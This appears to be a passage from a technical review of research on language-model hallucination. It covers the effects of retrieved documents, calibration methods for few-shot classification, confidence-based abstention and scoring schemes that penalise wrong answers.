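With retrieved documents, Mistral's right answers on MuSiQue rose by 22 points, mostly in place of abstentions. Its wrong answers fell by 4 points on MuSiQue, which could be chance, and by 16 points on HotpotQA. The documents therefore didn't increase its errors on either set, even though more than half of the MuSiQue questions came with documents that were insufficient to answer them.

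Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without documents and 66.1% with insufficient ones. The first figure appears to cover all the questions, while the second covers only those whose documents were insufficient. Those questions may be harder, so the difference may overstate the harm the documents did.

### Documents that contradict what the model recalls

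A document can contradict what a model learned in training because the facts have since changed. Rashtchian and Juan mention the question of how many food allergens must appear on labels in the United States. The answer has been nine since sesame was added in 2023. A model trained on older text may answer eight, and should use the document's newer figure instead.

In other cases the document is wrong. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, use a passage altered to give the number of human chromosomes as 2 instead of 46. They score answers for faithfulness to the passage, so the true answer, 46, counts as a hallucination.

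The researchers first asked Llama 2 7B each question five times without the passage, and kept only questions for which it gave the remembered answer at least four times. They then sorted the cases by whether the model preferred the passage's answer or its own, and used 1,000 of each kind. This equal split helped them study the model's internal activity, but it doesn't show how often the model rejects a document.

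Their other experiment used false demonstrations, such as one that gives helium as the element with the symbol H. The test question might then be which color lies between red and yellow, so the model couldn't copy a false answer from the demonstration. A model that replied falsely may have been continuing the pattern of false answers, but it may also have been following the label, because the prompts replaced "answer" with "wrong answer".

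Evidence is mixed on whether models follow a retrieved document or their memory when the two conflict. According to Tao and colleagues' review of earlier work, larger models adapt better to a document that contradicts their memory, while smaller ones often keep to what they learned. Larger models also followed flipped labels more readily in the Google experiments. But the review also cites cases in which researchers struggled to make models give up remembered answers. When documents conflict with each other, labeling one as authoritative isn't enough to settle the conflict, since the models in Chen and colleagues' tests usually didn't favor the passage marked as primary.

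### Answers that depart from a correct document

A model can misreport an answer even when the document is right and contains it. In Joren and colleagues' test, models gave wrong answers to 3–25% of the questions whose documents held enough information to answer them. Some of those documents may have contained errors, but models also failed to combine facts or do the necessary arithmetic.

In Chen and colleagues' test on RAGTruth, models chose the fact supported by the document only about 62% of the time. Every case came from a place where a model had already made an error, so this figure is not a general success rate.

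HalluHard tests whether newer models are faithful to the sources they cite. It has 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming. Another model generates follow-up questions, and the model under test has to cite a source for each factual claim. Outside programming, an automatic judge extracts the claims and checks whether each cited source exists and supports the claim, reading the full text where necessary. For programming, the judge checks for invented packages and functions.

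Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of about 60% without web search and about 30% with it, which was the best result of any model tested. Part of the improvement is expected, because a model without search has to recall its citations from memory and may invent them. With search, a common remaining error is citing a real source for something it doesn't say. One model, for example, correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but claimed that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, whereas the paper says that its reference answers should not change over time.

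The 30% figure counts unsupported claims, some of which may be true. As with FActScore, a model could improve its result by making fewer claims. In a check of about 120 claims from research questions, the judge agreed with human annotators on whether a source supported a claim 87.9% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The measured rate could therefore be off by several points, but the judge's errors are unlikely to account for most of the 30%. Errors became more common later in the conversations, which Fan and colleagues attribute to models building on their earlier mistakes.

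### Toxic and biased sources

Researchers have published far less about how retrieved documents affect toxic output. *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023) provides one direct comparison, testing RETRO, a base model trained to use retrieved text, on RealToxicityPrompts. Passages retrieved for toxic sentence openings tended to be toxic, and retrieval raised toxicity more for those openings than for non-toxic ones. The retrieved text had an average toxicity score of 0.177, compared with 0.146 for RETRO's output.

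The choice of source made some difference. Passages from Wikipedia had a lower average score of 0.132, and with them RETRO's toxicity probability was 35%, compared with 37% for a similar GPT model without retrieval. This small gain comes from a base model completing sentences, which is a different task from a current assistant answering a polite question from a web page.

Retrieval can also be used to reduce toxicity. *Goodtriever* (2023) looks up examples in an external store and uses them to adjust the probabilities of the next word. This method is closer to self-debiasing than to giving a model documents to read, so it doesn't show what happens when a search returns an abusive page.

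The closest evidence on current assistants concerns harmful advice rather than toxic wording. Liu and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro seldom gave unsafe answers when a search system retrieved a mixture of safe and harmful documents. None of these trials measured whether pages biased against a group of people make an assistant's answers more biased. Researchers could test this by asking the same model the same questions with biased pages, neutral pages and no pages. They would also have to score quotations separately, because an accurate summary of a hateful page may repeat its language without endorsing it.

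## Tests of calibration for few-shot classification

Calibration adjusts the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers, whereas instructions and retrieved documents change the prompt. Researchers have mostly tested it on classification, where the model chooses from a fixed set of labels. To classify a film review, for example, a program gives the model a few labeled reviews followed by the new one, then picks whichever of "positive" and "negative" the model rates as the more probable next word.

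### How a prompt favors some labels

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues found in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) that the order of the demonstrations can determine whether a few-shot classifier is accurate or close to chance. They gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labeled reviews from SST-2, a sentiment test, and tried every possible order. Accuracy could vary from 54.3% to 93.4%. In a prompt with two reviews, accuracy was 88.5% with the negative review first and 51.3% with it last.

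GPT-3 tended to repeat the label that was most common in the prompt, and this tendency was even stronger for the label nearest the end. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the model labeled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative, although half were positive. It was also more likely to predict labels whose words were common in its training text. On DBPedia, a set of articles divided evenly among 14 categories, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

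A single demonstration can be worse than none. Adding one correctly labeled article to the prompt lowered the small GPT-3's accuracy on DBPedia from 36.0% to 25.9%, because the model often repeated that article's label.

### Dividing out the preference

A biased classifier may still give positive reviews higher scores than negative ones. With one of Zhao and colleagues' prompts, GPT-3 gave too many reviews a positive score above 50%, but a cut-off of 68% would have classified 94% of the reviews correctly. Finding the best cut-off normally takes labeled data, but contextual calibration estimates it without any by having the model classify an input with no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model should give each label the same score for such an input. After two demonstrations, one negative and one positive, GPT-3 scored "N/A" as 61.8% positive.

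The method divides each label's score by the score that label received for the content-free input:

ratio(label) = p(label | text, prompt) / p(label | "N/A", prompt).

It then divides each ratio by the sum of all the ratios, so that the results add up to 1. Suppose the model scores "N/A" as 0.7 positive and 0.3 negative, and a test review as 0.6 positive and 0.4 negative:

| Label | Score for "N/A" | Score for the review | Ratio | Corrected score |
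|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Negative | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.33 | 0.61 |

The correction changes the label from positive to negative because the model gave the review a lower probability of being positive than it gave an empty input. With two labels, the correction only moves the cut-off for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.7.

Zhao and colleagues averaged the scores for three content-free inputs and repeated each few-shot test with five random sets of demonstrations. The table shows some of their results, including two in which the correction did not help. AGNews sorts news stories by topic, and RTE tests whether one sentence follows from another.

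| Test | GPT-3 parameters | Demonstrations | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia | 2.7 billion | 1 | 25.9% | 61.6% |
| SST-2 | 2.7 billion | 8 | 54.0% | 82.0% |
| AGNews | 175 billion | 4 | 61.0% | 85.9% |
| SST-2 | 175 billion | 8 | 95.6% | 95.3% |
| RTE | 175 billion | 8 | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The large GPT-3 made almost no errors on SST-2 for calibration to correct. It made many on RTE, but something other than a simple preference for one label evidently caused them. The choice of content-free input also affects accuracy. On SST-2 with one demonstration, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% when the content-free input was "the", and 79.4% when it was "the man".

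### Random words and real texts

Testing a model with the input "N/A" can't reveal a preference that comes from the vocabulary of the texts being classified. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with GPT-J and a set of tweets labeled "hate" or "neutral". GPT-J favored neither label when given random English words, but it put the probability of "hate" at 95% when given random words from the tweets. It also labeled most of the real tweets as hate, regardless of which demonstrations were in the prompt.

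Fei and colleagues call this domain-label bias and measure it as

bias = ½ × Σ |p(label | random English words) − p(label | random words from the dataset)|,

where the sum runs over the labels. If the scores move from 50% each to 95% and 5%, the bias is 0.45.

Their remedy, domain-context calibration, replaces "N/A" with strings of random words from the task's own unlabeled texts. Each string is as long as an average text. The program averages the label scores over 20 strings and divides by that average:

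ratio(label) = p(label | text, prompt) / [(1/20) × Σ p(label | random string, prompt)].

Fei and colleagues tested their method on 24 datasets with eight demonstrations per prompt. They scored the results by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each label, so a classifier that labels everything as hate does badly. GPT-J averaged about 49 without correction, 50 with contextual calibration and 59 with the new method. They report the gain from 49 to 59 as 20%, relative to the uncorrected score, and a gain of 18% for GPT-3.

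Both methods can fail when the input has two parts. QNLI, for instance, asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. If "N/A" fills both places, the question and the sentence match, which may make the model more likely to predict "yes". Dividing by the resulting score then pushes real examples too far towards "no". In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) found that contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S on QNLI from 81.2% to 56.9%, and domain-context calibration lowered it to 65.6%. They suspect that random words can also seem related by accident.

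Batch calibration avoids artificial inputs. The model classifies a batch of *M* real, unlabeled texts, and the program treats each label's average score as the bias:

score(label) = log p(label | text, prompt) − (1/M) × Σ log p(label | text *i*, prompt).

Subtracting logarithms has the same effect as dividing probabilities. Zhou and colleagues found that about ten unlabeled texts were enough for good results, and the method needs no extra calls to the model. The table gives average accuracy on 13 tests, most of which involve comparing two texts.

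| Correction | PaLM 2-S | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 75.2% |
| Contextual | 62.4% | 77.8% |
| Domain-context | 65.0% | 76.9% |
| Batch | 74.4% | 81.1% |

Despite its average gain, batch calibration lowered PaLM 2-L's accuracy by about 3 points on each of two paraphrase tests, MRPC and QQP, and by 1.6 points on COPA, a test of cause and effect. Someone with a few hundred labeled examples should therefore check that a correction helps on their task before using it.

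### Does the confidence match the accuracy?

These corrections are meant to make the model pick the right label more often. They don't make the scores reliable as probabilities, so the corrected 0.61 in the example above doesn't mean that "negative" has a 61% chance of being right. Zhao and colleagues distinguish their goal from confidence calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

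The usual measure of that agreement is expected calibration error (ECE). A program sorts predictions into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (predictions in group / all predictions) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

With 100 invented predictions in three groups, the calculation is:

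| Predictions | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95% | 48 | 80% | 15 points | 9.0 |
| 30 | 75% | 21 | 70% | 5 points | 1.5 |
| 10 | 55% | 6 | 60% | 5 points | 0.5 |

The ECE is 9.0 + 1.5 + 0.5, or 11%. The classifier is overconfident in the first two groups and underconfident in the third, and both kinds of error add to the ECE. A poor classifier can still have a low ECE. For example, one that guesses at random between two equally common labels and reports 50% confidence each time has an ECE of about zero.

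*A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured accuracy and ECE as the number of demonstrations increased. The table shows results for LLaMA-30B, a base model from Meta. In the last three tests, the model wrote out its reasoning before it answered.

| Test | Accuracy, 0 | Accuracy, 1 | Accuracy, 8 | ECE, 0 | ECE, 1 | ECE, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
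| AGNews | 37.0% | 83.0% | 85.5% | 26.1% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| RTE | 67.2% | 74.2% | 75.2% | 2.3% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| CB | 50.0% | 69.6% | 79.6% | 6.9% | 31.2% | 18.1% |
| SST-2 | 60.7% | 93.0% | 96.4% | 8.3% | 16.3% | 8.0% |
| StrategyQA | 45.0% | 61.9% | 66.5% | 20.4% | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 35.6% | 58.9% | 65.3% | 4.8% | 23.2% | 28.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 38.6% | 56.1% | 66.2% | 3.6% | 23.1% | 19.1% |

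Adding the first demonstration raised accuracy on every test. It usually raised expected calibration error (ECE) too, often sharply, though not on AGNews or StrategyQA. Adding more demonstrations then reduced ECE on some tests, such as CB and SST-2, but increased it on CommonsenseQA.

Greater confidence in false answers can't be the main explanation for LLaMA's higher ECE on SST-2 when it was given demonstrations. With one demonstration, LLaMA was right 93% of the time. Since confidence can't exceed 100%, overconfidence can account for at most 7 points of the 16.3% ECE. The other 9.3 points or more must come from underconfidence, in groups of answers where the model's accuracy was higher than its confidence.

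The results on the reasoning tests are more worrying. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models and longer prompts increased the share of wrong answers given with high confidence. The total number of wrong answers still fell, so the demonstrations helped anyone who only needed the label. But someone who checks only the low-confidence answers could miss a larger share of the errors.

Varied demonstrations also seem to improve accuracy and calibration. On SST-2, eight different demonstrations gave the smaller LLaMA-7B an accuracy of 95.4% and an ECE of 6.4%. Repeating one example instead gave an accuracy of 82.0% and an ECE of 11.1% with one method of repetition, and 60.7% and 21.9% with another.

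Temperature scaling is the standard way to correct a model's confidence. It divides the model's raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence of every prediction, and one below 1 raises it. The ranking of the labels stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

Zhang and colleagues found that temperature scaling helped too little. With one demonstration on SST-2, Llama 2 7B had an expected calibration error of 22.3%, and temperature scaling lowered it only to 17.6%, even with a separate temperature for each prompt. Scaling-binning, which adjusts the scores, sorts them into groups, and replaces each score with its group's average, lowered the error to 0.4%. However, it requires a set of labeled examples for each task, which few-shot prompting is supposed to make unnecessary.

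### Using the demonstrations as a test

The demonstrations already have labels, so they can show how far to trust the model. Suppose it predicts the labels of ten demonstrations with about 95% confidence and gets only six right. A confidence of 95% on the next text is then probably too high. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, built this idea into a small neural network called CalibFormer. It works as follows:

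1. The language model predicts the label of each demonstration in turn, having seen only the labels of the earlier ones.
2. At each position, a program records the probabilities of the model's top two labels. It also records whether the previous prediction was right, how much probability the model had given to the correct label, and the squared error of that probability.
3. CalibFormer reads this record, together with the top two probabilities for the new text, and estimates the chance that the model's answer to the new text is right.
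4. The program finds the temperature that gives the model's chosen label exactly that confidence.

CalibFormer doesn't use the texts or the language model's internals, so it can work with closed models that provide their label probabilities. Dhar and colleagues trained it on three open models and ten classification tasks, then tested it on four other models and up to eight other tasks. They chose the demonstrations either at random or for their similarity to the new text. The table gives average ECE, with the better of two forms of temperature scaling for comparison. Both forms set the temperature from the model's predictions on the demonstrations.

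| Model | Demonstrations | No correction | Temperature scaling | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Similar | 18.3% | 8.4% | 6.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | Random | 25.7% | 9.1% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Similar | 8.3% | 6.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Random | 10.2% | 7.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Similar | 10.2% | 6.6% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Random | 12.2% | 6.7% | 4.5% |

CalibFormer cut ECE by more than half in most rows, but temperature scaling alone achieved much of that reduction. Temperature scaling did far better here than in Zhang and colleagues' tests, which used older models and different tasks. The two sets of ECE figures also aren't directly comparable, because Dhar and colleagues used a version of the measure that smooths over the boundaries between groups. The Gemini averages cover only four tasks.

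Most of the benefit seems to come from the record of successes and failures, and little from the design of the network. In a test on three models, CalibFormer reduced average ECE from 18.1% to 5.4%. A version given only the model's confidence and whether the model was right reached 5.5%. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, reached 5.7% with summaries of the same record.

CalibFormer occasionally worsened calibration. On medical exam questions, it raised Qwen3.5-9B's ECE from 4.4% to 5.6% when the model had similar demonstrations and was already well calibrated. Dhar and colleagues also tested a label-bias correction related to contextual calibration. With random demonstrations, it raised Phi-4-mini's average ECE from 25.7% to 27.8%. Correcting label bias, which is also called calibration, can therefore widen the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

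### Effects on false statements

None of these corrections changes the text when a model writes a biography. They could help a classifier judge whether a document supports a claim, a task close to RTE and QNLI, but a person or program would still have to remove the unsupported claim. Correcting a classifier's confidence doesn't change its answers, but a program can use the confidence scores to withhold doubtful ones. Researchers have also tested this on free-text answers.

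Zhao and colleagues applied contextual calibration to one test of factual recall, LAMA, in which the model completes a sentence such as "Obama was born in" with a single token. They found that accurate demonstrations can cause false answers because the model copies from them. With four demonstrations, the small GPT-3 repeated an answer from the prompt 50.2% of the time, but the right answer was among those four only 24.7% of the time. At least a quarter of its answers were therefore copied from the prompt and wrong.

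To correct this preference, they replaced the subject with "N/A", as in "N/A was born in", and adjusted the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| GPT-3 parameters | Demonstrations | No correction | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 0 | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| 2.7 billion | 4 | 35.8% | 37.4% |
| 2.7 billion | 8 | 42.5% | 42.5% |
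| 175 billion | 0 | 23.5% | 30.1% |
| 175 billion | 4 | 62.0% | 61.8% |
| 175 billion | 8 | 63.8% | 63.6% |

The small GPT-3 gave far more right answers with demonstrations than without them, despite the copying. Calibration helped mainly when there were no demonstrations, and made almost no difference with four or eight. Some of the gain without demonstrations may not mean fewer falsehoods, since a base model can continue "Obama was born in" with "a", which is not an answer. These results are weak support for using calibration against hallucination, and they come from one-token answers by base models from 2020.

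### Few-shot classifiers as toxicity filters

Calibration could reduce toxic output indirectly if a few-shot classifier screens a chatbot's replies before users see them. Fei and colleagues' tests included several sets of hateful or offensive posts. The table shows macro-F1 scores with eight demonstrations.

| Posts | Model | No correction | Contextual | Domain-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets | GPT-J | 32.8 | 36.4 | 61.2 |
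| Hateful tweets | GPT-3 | 36.8 | 49.5 | 59.0 |
| Offensive tweets | GPT-J | 59.4 | 51.0 | 68.3 |
| Offensive tweets | GPT-3 | 59.3 | 60.5 | 64.8 |
| White-supremacist forum | GPT-J | 51.5 | 41.6 | 57.3 |
| White-supremacist forum | GPT-3 | 49.9 | 47.0 | 52.0 |

Domain-context calibration scored highest in all six rows, while contextual calibration lowered the score in three. Even the best scores are poor. Random guessing would score about 50 on the hateful tweets, where the two labels are almost equally common.

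Adding demonstrations did little to help GPT-3 classify tweets. Averaged over tests of detecting hateful, offensive and ironic tweets, it scored 51.5 with no demonstrations, 47.4 with eight and 48.0 with 16. With domain-context calibration to correct its bias, it scored 61.4, 61.8 and 63.1 respectively, so calibration helped much more than adding demonstrations.

Newer models detect toxicity better, but adding examples to the prompt still gives mixed results. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, tested models on 982 posts that students had labeled as toxic or not. Without examples, GPT-4o labeled 75% correctly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B each 77%, and Llama 3.1 8B 73%. The researchers then added up to six similar posts with their labels. This improved toxicity detection only for GPT-4o, and only with three or more examples. RoBERTa, a much smaller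 model the researchers trained on labeled posts, reached 79%, although a two-point lead on 982 posts could be due to chance.

In *Combating Toxic Language*, examples also did not help GPT-4.1 find toxic comments by software developers. Neither study shows that few-shot prompts make detection reliably better or worse. Detection is difficult partly because people disagree about what is toxic. Atil and colleagues' annotators had an agreement score of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

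Neither study tested the classifier as a filter on a chatbot's replies, but the published figures allow a rough estimate of how it would perform. Without demonstrations, GPT-4o caught 85% of the toxic posts, and 70% of the posts it flagged were toxic. Since 47% of the posts were toxic, it must have flagged about a third of the harmless ones. If a chatbot wrote 1,000 replies, ten of them toxic, a filter with the same error rates would stop eight or nine toxic replies and more than 300 harmless ones. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, because the harmless posts in this test often mention ethnic or religious groups and are harder to judge than ordinary replies.

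The rarity of toxic text also creates a problem for batch calibration. In one set of developers' comments described in *Combating Toxic Language*, only 4.4% are toxic. Suppose a classifier works perfectly on a batch of 100 comments, giving the four toxic ones a toxicity score of 0.9 and the rest a score of 0.1. The average toxicity score is low because few comments are toxic, but batch calibration corrects this low average as if it were bias, lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to about 0.12. A harmless comment with a score of 0.2 would then count as toxic. Developers who use this method on a filter need either a batch with about as many toxic texts as harmless ones or labeled examples to set the strength of the correction.

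Better confidence estimates could help a filter decide which replies to block and which to send to a person. With random demonstrations, CalibFormer reduced Phi-4-mini's ECE from 19.9% to 9.0% on toxic comments from Wikipedia. On WildGuard, a set used to test safety filters, ECE fell from 46.5% to 9.3%, though one form of temperature scaling did slightly better, at 8.1%. Dhar and colleagues didn't test Gemini on either set.

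## Tests of confidence scores for withholding doubtful answers

A program can use a confidence score to decide which answers a user sees. It compares each answer's score with a threshold and replaces any answer below it with "I don't know". Raising the threshold removes false answers, but also some right ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 73 right. With invented numbers, three thresholds might give these results:

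| Threshold | Answers shown | Right | Wrong | Share of shown answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 73 | 27 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 71 | 19 | 79% |
| 0.7 | 70 | 61 | 9 | 87% |
| 0.9 | 40 | 38 | 2 | 95% |

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 withholds seven more false answers and 23 more right ones. That is worthwhile only if a false answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good.

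For this to work, right answers must tend to score higher than wrong ones, but the scores don't have to be well calibrated. If every score in the example were half as large, a threshold of 0.35 would give the same result as 0.7 does now. But someone who kept the threshold at 0.7, expecting answers at least 70% likely to be right, would see no answers.

A classifier's confidence score can be the probability of the label it outputs. Free text needs another method, because a sentence's probability depends on its wording as well as its meaning. "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" give the same answer, but a model assigns them different probabilities.

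### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had Anthropic's base models grade their own answers. The model first answers a question. It then receives a second prompt containing the question and the answer, with the choices "(A) True" and "(B) False". The confidence score, called P(True), is the probability that the model gives to "(A)".

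The tests of P(True) covered trivia, missing last words, arithmetic, maths word problems and short computer programs. Without demonstrations, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 demonstrations of the grading task, it was reasonably well calibrated. The demonstrations did less to help the models tell right answers from wrong ones, so their main benefit was that an answer scored at a threshold such as 0.5 had roughly that chance of being right.

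Answers from the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, were far more likely to be right if their P(True) was above 50%. This advantage grew with model size. Models of every size graded smaller models' answers more accurately than their own, probably because a model tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible. Showing a model five of its own attempts before it graded one of them made its grading of short answers more accurate, but helped less with programs and maths solutions.

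The models were much worse at rejecting every option in a multiple-choice question. Accuracy fell sharply when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", and giving the models 20 demonstrations didn't help. The models tended to avoid choosing that option, which partly explains the drop.

They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They measured the quality of these predictions by AUROC, the probability that a question the model can answer gets a higher score than one it can't. Random guessing would give 0.5. A model trained on trivia questions reached 0.864 on new trivia but only 0.606 when the task was to supply the missing last word of a passage. Training on several kinds of task, including missing words, raised the missing-word result to 0.853. A confidence score that works on one kind of question may need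 retesting before anyone relies on it for another.

Demonstrations can also help a model judge text that another model wrote. In *Geometry-Aware Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Bodla, Bhatnagar and Yang (2026) trained a small network to choose two demonstrations for this task. In most tests, these led to more accurate judgements than demonstrations chosen by simpler methods, such as matching shared wording. But the model gave a label rather than a score, so a user couldn't adjust how many answers to withhold.

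### Comparing repeated answers

When a model doesn't know something, it may give a different answer each time it is asked, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* calls such arbitrary or conflicting answers confabulation.

Semantic entropy measures this variation. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe its use in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The model answers the same question several times, and a program groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second model can judge. The program then calculates

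semantic entropy = −Σ p(group) × log p(group),

where the sum runs over the groups. In the simplest version, p(group) is the share of answers in that group. Suppose the question is where a particular chemist died. With natural logarithms, five answers could give these results:

| Five answers | Size of groups | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Paris; in Paris; Paris, France; she died in Paris; it was Paris | 5 | 0 |
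| Paris; in Paris; Paris, France; Lyon; Geneva | 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 |
| Paris; Lyon; Geneva; Rome; Vienna | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 |

The program withholds the answer if the entropy is above a chosen limit. Without grouping, the first row would also score 1.61, because its five answers are all worded differently.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a cruder check that needs only two answers to each question. The model judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, the user gets the first one. If not, the model abstains. The researchers ran this check in February 2026 on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. They published each model's accuracy and its right answers minus its wrong ones, which is enough to calculate the rates of wrong answers and abstentions to within about a percentage point.

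| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Declined, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, and a third of Claude's, but it also removed between 8% and 27% of each model's right answers. This was much better than withholding answers at random. Claude declined about a third of the questions without the check, so it may have had fewer easily detectable guesses to remove. The check takes three calls to the model instead of one.

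### Estimating whether an answer fits its examples

Those methods can be used with any prompt. *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) presents a method specifically for few-shot prompts, which estimates how likely a model is to give an answer that doesn't fit the task shown in the prompt's demonstrations.

They adopt the Bayesian view of in-context learning, in which the model infers a hidden task from the examples. Suppose the only example is "France: Paris". The task could be to name each country's capital or its largest city. For Australia, "Canberra" fits the first task and "Sydney" fits the second.

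For a given task and question, Jesson and colleagues define a likely set, which contains the correct response with a probability of at least 1 − ε. They call any answer outside this set a hallucination. If ε is 0.05, for instance, the set covers at least 95% of the probability. The true hallucination rate is the chance that the model's answer falls outside the likely set for the real task. Since the real task is unknown, they average over the tasks that the demonstrations leave open:

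posterior hallucination rate = Σ p(task | demonstrations) × p(answer outside the task's likely set | demonstrations).

The sum becomes an integral when the possible tasks form a continuous range. Suppose "France: Paris" leaves the two tasks equally likely, and the model answers "Canberra" half the time and "Sydney" the other half. The rate is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%. If adding a second demonstration, "Brazil: Brasília", raises the probability of the capital-city task to 99% and the probability of the answer "Canberra" to 99%, the rate falls to about 2%.

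A language model doesn't come with a list of possible tasks and their probabilities. The researchers therefore have it imagine more examples:

1. The model continues the prompt with new questions and answers of its own. If it writes "Brazil: São Paulo", for instance, it has settled on largest cities.
2. With this longer prompt, the model answers the real question many times. A program finds the probability of each answer and sets a cut-off so that a share ε of the answers falls below it.
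3. The model answers the question many times with only the original demonstrations. The program works out how probable each of these answers would be under the longer prompt, and counts those below the cut-off as hallucinations.
4. The program repeats the process with other imagined examples and averages the results.

The estimated rate is low when the imagined examples all point to the same task, because most of the answers fit, and high when they point to different tasks, because many do not.

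Jesson and colleagues first tested this on a model trained to predict points on randomly generated curves. Because they knew each curve, they could calculate the true hallucination rate. Both the true and the estimated rate fell as they gave the model more points. The estimate was close with few points but tended to be too low with many.

They then tested Llama 2 7B on six text classification tasks, with between two and 32 demonstrations. The estimate closely followed the actual error rate for film reviews, news topics, and sentences labeled as subjective or objective. It was inaccurate for matching medical questions and for two tests of whether one sentence follows from another, all tasks on which Llama did little better than chance. The imagined examples come from the same model, so they can contain the same mistakes, and the method can fail to warn a user when the model cannot do the task.

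In these comparisons with actual errors, ε was 0.75, so only highly probable answers counted as acceptable. The estimate also tracked another measure at ε = 0.05. That measure used Llama itself, given additional real examples, to identify unlikely answers, so it provides weaker evidence about correctness.

A low estimated rate also doesn't mean that an answer is true. If every demonstration has the same kind of false label, a false answer that copies the pattern fits the task. An accurate description can also count as an error. In one example, Llama had to sort a story about canoeists into a news category, and some of its answers were "Olympics", but the demonstrations used "Sports".

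The method could help a developer decide whether a prompt has enough demonstrations, once tests with labeled data show that the model can do the task. It takes a lot of computation for routine use. With the settings used for Llama, each estimate took about 1,000 sampled answers, in addition to the imagined examples. The method also needs the probabilities of the answers, but unlike semantic entropy, it doesn't require a separate judgement of their meaning.

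Jesson and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers found in-context learning fails strict tests of Bayesian inference. They argue that it is still a useful approximation, and their results support this for tasks the model can already do reasonably well.

### Making wrong answers costly

The two-answer check lowered accuracy in all four models, so a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would give each one a lower score with the check than without it. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues argued that such scoring rewards guessing, which helps explain why hallucinations persist. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The other, WildBench, may give "I don't know" a lower score than a helpful answer with factual errors.

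Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. o4-mini got 20.6% of questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini therefore scored lower on the original test because it declined more questions.

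Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target in the prompt. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The penalty is 1 for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.)

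With a target of 75%, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right. At 80%, answering gains 0.2 points on average (0.8 − 3 × 0.2), while at 70% it loses 0.2.

In 2026, the researchers tested whether models respond to such targets. They presented the same incentive as partial credit for abstaining, which leads to the same best strategy. The table shows right answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions, which is the score when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1.

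| Model | Penalty not stated | Incentive stated | Incentive stated, with two-answer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

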